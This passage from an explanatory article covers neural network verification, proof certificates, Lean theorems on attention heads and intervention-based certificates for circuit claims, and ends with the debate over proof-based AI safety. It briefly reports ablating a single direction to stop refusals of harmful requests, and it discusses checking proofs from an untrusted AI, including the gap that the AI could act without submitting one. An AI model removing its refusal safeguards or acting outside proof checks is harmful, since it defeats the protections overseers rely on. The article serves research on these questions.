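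The competition's benchmark with hidden counterexamples is a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that all of its properties were false in 2025, so a developer could have avoided mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version seems to include some true properties, since five tools each got credit for 14 proofs. Out of 60 questions, NeuralSAT received 8 penalties and α,β-CROWN received 1.

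Across the main track, five of the thirteen tools had no penalties, including Vibecheck, which was written with an AI coding tool. The other eight had between 1 and 955. These totals combine false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate had 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that processes its counterexamples.

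Judging counterexamples also involves rounding. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

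A verifier can also check its bounds against activations from sampled runs, as ACT does. In the exclusive-or network, h2 is 1 at (1, 1), so if a verifier put its upper bound over the unit square at 0.8, running the network on that input would expose the bug. Passing such a test does not prove the bounds correct.

### Proofs for a small checker

A verifier's bugs matter less if it emits a proof that can be checked. For example, the claim might be that y = s − 2·h2 never exceeds 1 on the unit square, where s = x1 + x2 as before. A certificate can consist of two multipliers, one for each of the solver's constraints h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ s − 1. With multipliers of 1 and 1, the inequalities add up to 2·h2 ≥ s − 1, so y ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1, which proves the claim. If a faulty solver returned 2 and 0, the sum would be 2·h2 ≥ 0, which gives only y ≤ s ≤ 2, so the checker would reject the certificate.

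The checker only needs to confirm that the multipliers are not negative and compute the sum, which it can do in exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers or whether it rounded. For a proof that splits the domain, the certificate contains multipliers for each case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover the whole domain.

Isac and colleagues described a proof-producing verifier in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach works for one verifier and cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even if proofs were mandatory, a checker would confirm only that the proof fits the stated constraints. If the verifier had written down the wrong constraints for a pooling layer, the checker could still accept the proof because its arithmetic would be correct.

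### TorchLean

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people can also state theorems and write proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof. TorchLean, the system that George and colleagues describe, defines a network once in Lean as a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning. It can evaluate the same graph with real numbers, with intervals, or with a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic.

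Outside solvers can supply the bounds, the slopes of the lines and the chosen signs of units. Lean treats these as suggestions and recomputes the steps. The theorem behind such a checker has the form:

if the checker accepts certificate C for graph G and property P, then G has property P

Defining the operations explicitly also exposes some errors unrelated to solvers. For example, a softmax that exponentiates a logit of 100 directly in single precision exceeds the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and can return NaN. Subtracting the largest logit first avoids this overflow and is mathematically equivalent.

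The results so far are modest. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, Lean confirmed robustness on 318 of 360 test images, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each. The classifier labelled 349 of the 360 correctly. A linear classifier is the easiest case because its worst-case disturbance has a simple formula. On 30 competition-style questions about larger digit networks, the checks in Lean proved 6, while an outside α-CROWN program found sufficient bounds for 13.

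Even those 6 proofs depend on fast built-in floating-point numbers that Lean's kernel cannot reason about. TorchLean's own model of single precision would remove this dependence, but one stage of a controller-training task took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. Programs that run on graphics processors also remain outside the proof, so someone still has to test whether they match the definitions. George and colleagues list these assumptions, which makes it easier to see what each result depends on.

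### Theorems about attention heads

Lean can also check general theorems about an architecture. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) ask how many heads a one-layer, attention-only transformer needs to compute a given function of n bits.

In their model, a head reads the bits from a fixed position. The attention weight for each bit takes one of two values, so it is a constant plus a multiple of the bit. The same is true of the weight times the value that the head copies. The head therefore contributes a ratio N/D to the final score, where N and D are weighted sums of the bits plus constants, and D is always positive. With one head, the model answers 1 when:

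c + N/D > 0, or equivalently c·D + N > 0

The left side of the second inequality is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so one head can compute only what Minsky and Papert's single unit can. Exclusive-or needs two heads. For any function that depends only on how many bits are 1, the number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Parity, which is whether the count is odd, changes at every step, so it needs n heads.

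GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found the main theorems and proofs in about nine and a half hours, then translated them into Lean in another 22 minutes. Some of its intermediate claims were wrong, and it repeated one incorrect explanation before correcting it. The Lean kernel checks the finished proofs, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. They still need to know that the formal statements match the paper's English statements, which a human Lean expert reviewed.

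A person needs to review the formal statement because a small mistake in it can change what the proof establishes. The heads represent a function f if the score exceeds a threshold *exactly when* f is 1. If someone instead wrote that the score exceeds the threshold *whenever* f is 1, a model with no heads and a very low threshold would represent every function, and Lean would accept a proof that no function needs any heads. The tool Comparator can check that a machine-written proof establishes exactly the statement that a person reviewed, but not whether the person reviewed it well.

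The theorems concern what the architecture can represent in exact arithmetic, with internal vectors as wide as necessary. They do not certify any trained network, but they can help researchers interpret one by showing whether it had to spread a computation over several heads or learned to do so when fewer would have been enough.

### Before accepting a certificate

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and saying which properties of a system someone has verified, and what the proof takes on trust. For a neural network, that suggests the following checks:

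1. Write the property as one sentence that gives the inputs, the outputs and any tolerance. For a theorem in a proof assistant, read the definitions too.
2. Find an input in the domain, and confirm that the verifier rejects a similar property that is false.
3. Match the fingerprint of the verified file with that of the deployed one, and compare their outputs on the same inputs.
4. Find out what arithmetic the proof uses, and whether its margin exceeds the rounding error on the deployed machine.
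5. Search for counterexamples using the deployed program and hardware.
6. Check the certificate with an independent program. If there is no certificate to check, use a second verifier that does not share libraries with the original one, and test both on hidden counterexamples.
7. Ask for a list of everything that nobody has proved, including solvers, graphics-processor code and conversion programs.

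## Weighing a proof against intervention evidence

A certificate can pass all of these checks and still reveal little about how the network works, because two networks can share a proved property while computing their answers differently.

### Same outputs, different insides

Suppose someone splits h2 in the exclusive-or network into two identical units, each with an output weight of −1:

h2a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

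h2b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2a − h2b

The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so no proof about inputs and outputs can be used to distinguish them, however large its domain. A single ablation is enough to show a difference. At (1, 1), zeroing h2 in the original network gives 2, while zeroing h2a in the other gives 2 − 1 = 1.

Whether this is a different *algorithm* is debatable. Both networks add up the inputs and subtract a correction when both inputs are on, but the second applies the correction in two halves. The ablation also distinguishes the networks only if the experimenter records y itself, because with the threshold at ½, outputs of 1 and 2 are the same wrong answer. With that threshold, h2a and h2b each pass all 12 of the earlier swaps for "x1 and x2" on their own.

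Another network computes the distance between the two inputs:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The alternative network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, so a proof on the corners cannot distinguish it from the original. Its first unit is active only at (1, 0) and its second only at (0, 1), and zeroing either one causes an error at that corner, whereas zeroing h2 in the original causes an error only at (1, 1). A verifier that compares the networks over the whole square will also find a difference, because at (0.5, 0.5) the original outputs 1 and the alternative outputs 0. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, that counterexample is irrelevant, and only examining the internal units can distinguish the two networks.

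Claims that a circuit computes something, or that a head is responsible for a behaviour, are causal claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends stating the *estimand*, the exact quantity a method is supposed to measure, because papers use words like "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities. In the split network, how far zeroing a unit moves y is one estimand and whether zeroing it changes the answer is another, and only the first distinguishes the split network from the original.

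### How many interventions a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a network's internals can be established with a finite number of interventions, and how many are needed. Earlier statistical work, such as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), evaluates one circuit that a researcher supplies. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also covers claims about whole classes of circuits, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer".

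Their "certificate" is weaker than a proof. It is a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it under this rule is at most α, usually 5%, however long the experiment runs.

The number of interventions depends on how hard it is to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this with the *information distance* D*, the average evidence per intervention against that most similar network, when the experimenter chooses the most informative mix of interventions. They prove that if D* is zero, no number of interventions can certify the claim. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs an average of at least

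ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. An experiment that adapts as it goes approaches this minimum as α gets very small.

For example, suppose that swapping a circuit's activations produces the predicted answer 95% of the time, and the claim is that it does so more than 90% of the time. The most similar false case is a circuit that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. For a true rate p and a threshold q:

D* = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

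This gives 0.0167. Dividing ln 20, which is about 3, by this value gives a minimum of about 179 interventions. If the circuit succeeds only 91% of the time, the minimum rises to about 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold quadruples the minimum.

An experimenter who can see only inputs and outputs has D* = 0 for any claim that is true of the split network and false of the original. In a noisy version of this situation, described by He and colleagues, a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) and a simple chain have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

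Under this definition, sampling also cannot certify a universal claim, such as that a swap *always* succeeds, but a proof sometimes can. A circuit that fails once in a million runs makes the claim false, and so does one that fails once in a billion. Because false cases can be arbitrarily close to the claim, D* is zero. On a finite list of n prompts, however, the closest false case fails on one prompt. Ruling it out takes about 3n random runs, or n runs if each prompt is tested once.

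#### One witness is enough

An experimenter can show that some set of at most k components succeeds more than 90% of the time by finding just one such set. He and colleagues call their method for such claims a *witness certificate*. In a simplified version, each candidate set has a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5.

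If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The probability that it ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. The average score over all candidates has the same property, so the experimenter can stop and assert the claim as soon as that average reaches 20. (The real method mixes several multipliers, because nobody knows the success rate in advance.)

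With 100 candidates, one good set must score 2,000 to raise the average to 20 by itself. Scores grow exponentially, so a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 455 runs to reach 2,000, compared with the 179 it would need to reach 20 as the only candidate. Testing the other sets takes additional runs.

He and colleagues compared their certificate with four rivals on the same sequences of interventions. These are the median costs for a small recurrent network with 42 candidate sets, the best of which succeeds 91% of the time against a threshold of 90%:

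| Method | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 5,230 |
| Witness certificate | 22,500 |
| A confidence limit per candidate, corrected for the number of candidates | 26,300 |
| The same, with a cruder limit | 55,100 |
| Product of all the candidates' scores | 165,000 |
| Product of scores that only reward success above the threshold | 230,000 |

The products are slow because every unsuccessful candidate lowers them. Across all the tests, the basic product needed 4.5 to 143 times as many interventions as the witness certificate. The ordinary correction for testing many candidates, with a sharp confidence limit, needed 0.7 to 1.5 times as many, so a researcher who already uses it would gain little by switching to the witness certificate.

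Researchers often test every candidate on a batch of prompts and report whether the best one clears the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. The witness certificate accepted no such claim in 3,600 trials on the language models.

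The opposite claim, that no smaller set is enough, requires evidence against every smaller set. Most sets take very few runs to rule out. If a set's true success rate is 90% or more, two failures in a row have a probability of at most 1%, so a set that never succeeds can be ruled out after two runs. But there are many sets, and ruling out every pair of heads in a language model took between 110,000 and 330,000 runs.

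#### Thirty small networks and six language models

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd. To find out which units store this, they let a network read three bits, replaced some of its hidden values with those produced by a different three bits, and let it read three more. The swap succeeded if the final answer was correct for the replacement bits followed by the last three. All 30 networks were 100% accurate on the task, but the smallest set of units that passed the 90% threshold for successful swaps contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

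These sizes are exact, since there are only 512 combinations of bits to check. Testing all 42 sets of up to three units on every combination takes 21,504 runs, slightly fewer than the 22,500 in the table. If the gap to the threshold were half as large, the witness certificate would need about 84,000 runs, but the exhaustive test would need no more than before. On a small network with few possible inputs, testing everything often takes fewer runs than careful sampling.

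The language models were GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from each other only in their random starting point. The task, as in Wang and colleagues' study, was to name the person who receives the gift or the flowers. At the last token, the researchers replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those from a prompt that repeats the other name. They counted a success if the model then preferred that prompt's answer. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

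| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed at 90% | Median interventions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

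GPT-2 small does differ from the other five models, since it needs three heads and they need two at any threshold from about 50% to 90%. The evidence that changing only the random seed produces a different circuit is weaker. At a 95% threshold, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads and the other three models need two, but only because the best pair falls below 95% in those two seeds and above it in the other three. In all five models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, which looks more like variations on one mechanism than five different ones.

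A circuit's size can therefore jump when a success rate moves slightly. In one of these models, the size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. He and colleagues found the same kind of jump in *integrated information*, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness and that they chose as a difficult test case. Claims about it could hold by a wide margin and still take an extremely large number of trials to certify. Among 6,000 small simulated networks, the 1% of true claims that took the most trials needed at least 880 times as many as the median.

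They then tested seven larger models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the names task and two others. Before starting, they recorded each claim and predicted how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The three failures all concerned sets of heads that succeeded about 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, against a threshold of 98%.

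In another test on five models, 120 to 200 runs were enough to certify that there is a single direction whose removal from the internal vectors stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to 1.4% or less. The researchers looked only for a refusal phrase in the first 12 tokens, so nonsense output would also count as not refusing.

#### What the guarantee assumes

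The guarantee holds only if the prompts are drawn independently from a fixed source. For the names task, the source is a program that fills in 12 sentence templates. A certified rate of 90% is an average over the sentences this program generates, so all the failures could come from one template, and the guarantee doesn't cover other wordings.

Like Somani's property for quotation marks, the score compares two candidate answers and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. One model was 98.3% accurate on multiple-choice questions by this measure, but the right letter was its most likely next token on only 7% of them.

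The circuits also include only attention heads at the last token. GPT-2 small's three heads are among those that Wang and colleagues describe as signaling the position of the repeated name. Once these heads carry the signal from the other prompt, later heads copy the other name without being changed themselves. Redirecting the answer therefore requires changing only three heads. This does not mean that the three heads could do the task with everything else removed, which is what faithfulness usually measures.

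The error level applies to each claim separately. If 220 claims each have a 5% risk of being false, an average of 11 could be false. When He and colleagues checked the certified sets on fresh prompts, every set exceeded its threshold, which makes that many errors unlikely. A statement that a circuit has *exactly* three heads combines up to three certificates, so its risk can reach 15%.

*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers often report a good validation score as if it identified a mechanism, without stating the assumptions that would justify that inference. Better statistics can show that the score is real, but they do not supply the missing assumptions.

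### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Question | Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Sizes reached | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ever fail here? | proof | no input in the domain fails, or one that does | seconds to minutes, sometimes days | routine up to about 35,000 parameters; larger if few inputs vary | reading "unknown" as "fails" |
| | sampled runs | a failure, or a limit on how often failures occur | 1,000 runs for a limit of 0.3% | any model one can run | reading "none found" as "none exist" |
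| Which parts matter? | proof | a circuit stays close to its network across a region | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | image networks with 8 to 72 components | patches too mild to remove any information |
| | interventions | some set of k heads redirects the answer at a stated rate | 32 to 45,000 runs per claim | 7.6 billion parameters | missing a backup |
| Is this the algorithm? | proof | the outputs match a program, or an accuracy bound that relies on the mechanism | pages of theorems, then seconds to minutes of computing | about 8,000 weights; single circuits in altered models the size of GPT-2 | taking equal outputs for equal steps |
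| | interventions | internal variables respond to swaps as the algorithm's would | a set of swaps per variable, plus training to find directions | 404,000 weights for a full specification | not testing a rival algorithm |
| Does it hold on new inputs? | proof | yes inside the domain, nothing outside it | can grow exponentially with the number of inputs | as for the first question | quoting the result without its domain |
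| | interventions | the expected rate on inputs from the same source | a fresh sample | any model one can run | assuming that the source stays the same |

Neither proofs nor interventions fully answer the question of which algorithm a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that researchers can show an explanatory theory to be false but cannot prove it true. Researchers can prove a consequence of an explanation, such as an accuracy bound, and try to refute the explanation with interventions whose results could contradict it but fit a rival explanation.

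On a small network with a finite domain, an intervention experiment can also be a proof. The 12 swaps for h2 covered every pair of different corners, so they proved that the unit plays the role of "x1 and x2" on that domain. Nobody can run every swap for a language model on all of English, so a researcher studying one has to choose which guarantee to give up.

### When the two disagree

**Ablation can suggest that a part is negligible when the proven bound is too loose to confirm it.** Suppose someone adds u − v to the output of the exclusive-or network, where u and v are both ReLU(x1 + x2 − ½). Removing the pair changes nothing. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1.5, so its bound on the pair's contribution runs from −1.5 to 1.5, which is wide enough to flip every answer.

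The next step is to search the domain for an input on which the part contributes a lot. If the search finds one, the sampled ablation missed it, and the part belongs in the explanation. If the largest contribution found is far below the bound, the bound is probably the problem. One then looks for why the terms cancel and uses that in the proof, here by merging the two identical units. If nobody can find a reason, it is best to report the measured effect and the proven bound together.

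When a circuit passes every sampled test but the verifier finds a counterexample, the first step is to run the counterexample through the original software, since rounding or a faulty export could have produced it. If the failure is real and the input belongs to the intended domain, the claim is false as stated, regardless of the sample results. The researcher can search for a better circuit with that input included, or weaken the claim to a success rate and estimate it on new inputs. If the input falls outside the intended domain, the specified domain was too wide, and the narrower claim should mention the exclusion.

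*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Such a circuit will fail a strict test of equivalence, but it may still be good evidence about which parts of the network contribute most to the behaviour.

A proof about a circuit can hold even when the full model has a backup route to the same behaviour, as Somani's audit showed. To test for a backup route, researchers can remove the proved circuit from the full model and see how much of the behaviour survives. If much of it does, they should describe the circuit as sufficient, search what remains of the model for the backup route, and then remove the circuit and the backup route together.

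Someone who wants to know whether the model can close quotations correctly can ignore the backup, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to account for any backup, because the model could still use it to produce that behaviour.

### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want to use proofs for far more than checking small circuits. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a related programme that would use a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world to prove that an AI system's effects meet a formal definition of safety.

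In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification cannot give strong guarantees against the main threats from AI any time soon, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and those threats are physical and social. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program's design, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Developers of self-driving cars also verify parts of the software, but they do not supply a proof that the car will not crash.

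He also thinks the required models are out of reach. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body's starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

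One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an inflated version of the proposals. According to this reader, the advocates' examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A program can check exactly whether a DNA sequence is on a list, whereas whether a sequence is harmful is a question about biology. A proof that a synthesiser never makes a listed sequence would be valuable, but it would not stop someone from ordering a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, and it would still assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

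Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems to be provably safe instead of verifying whatever already exists. He says his main aim is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on, against a specified class of attackers. He accepts that people rarely use formal methods today because they take so much work, but expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough before it is too late.

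Omohundro has so far been right on the narrow question of writing proofs, since machines have now written theorems about attention heads. But a person still had to review the formal statements, and making proofs easier to write does not shorten that review. People would also have to judge whether a formal definition of harm is right, which is the same problem on a much larger scale.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dickson about biology and says the proposals to verify DNA are wildly beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks such tools could not compete with generally capable AI if they were built instead of it.

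The results on small networks bear on the difficulty of bounding what a network does, which Dickson's first three objections leave aside. Even with a perfect model of the world, a proof that an AI system behaves safely would need such a bound. Verifiers already struggle to bound how vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters respond to small changes to a single image. Doing so for a language model with billions of parameters, across the range of ordinary conversation, would be far harder.

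To get around this obstacle, Omohundro proposes that an untrusted AI should supply its code, designs or planned actions with a proof that they meet a stated goal, and that a small trusted program should check the proof before anyone uses them. Nobody then needs to understand or verify the network, just as a checker need not know how a solver found its multipliers. This works for outputs whose safety people can define precisely, such as a program that must never leak a key. It offers no protection if the system can act without submitting a proof, and it cannot cover advice, persuasion or most other uses of language, because nobody has a formal definition of safety for them.
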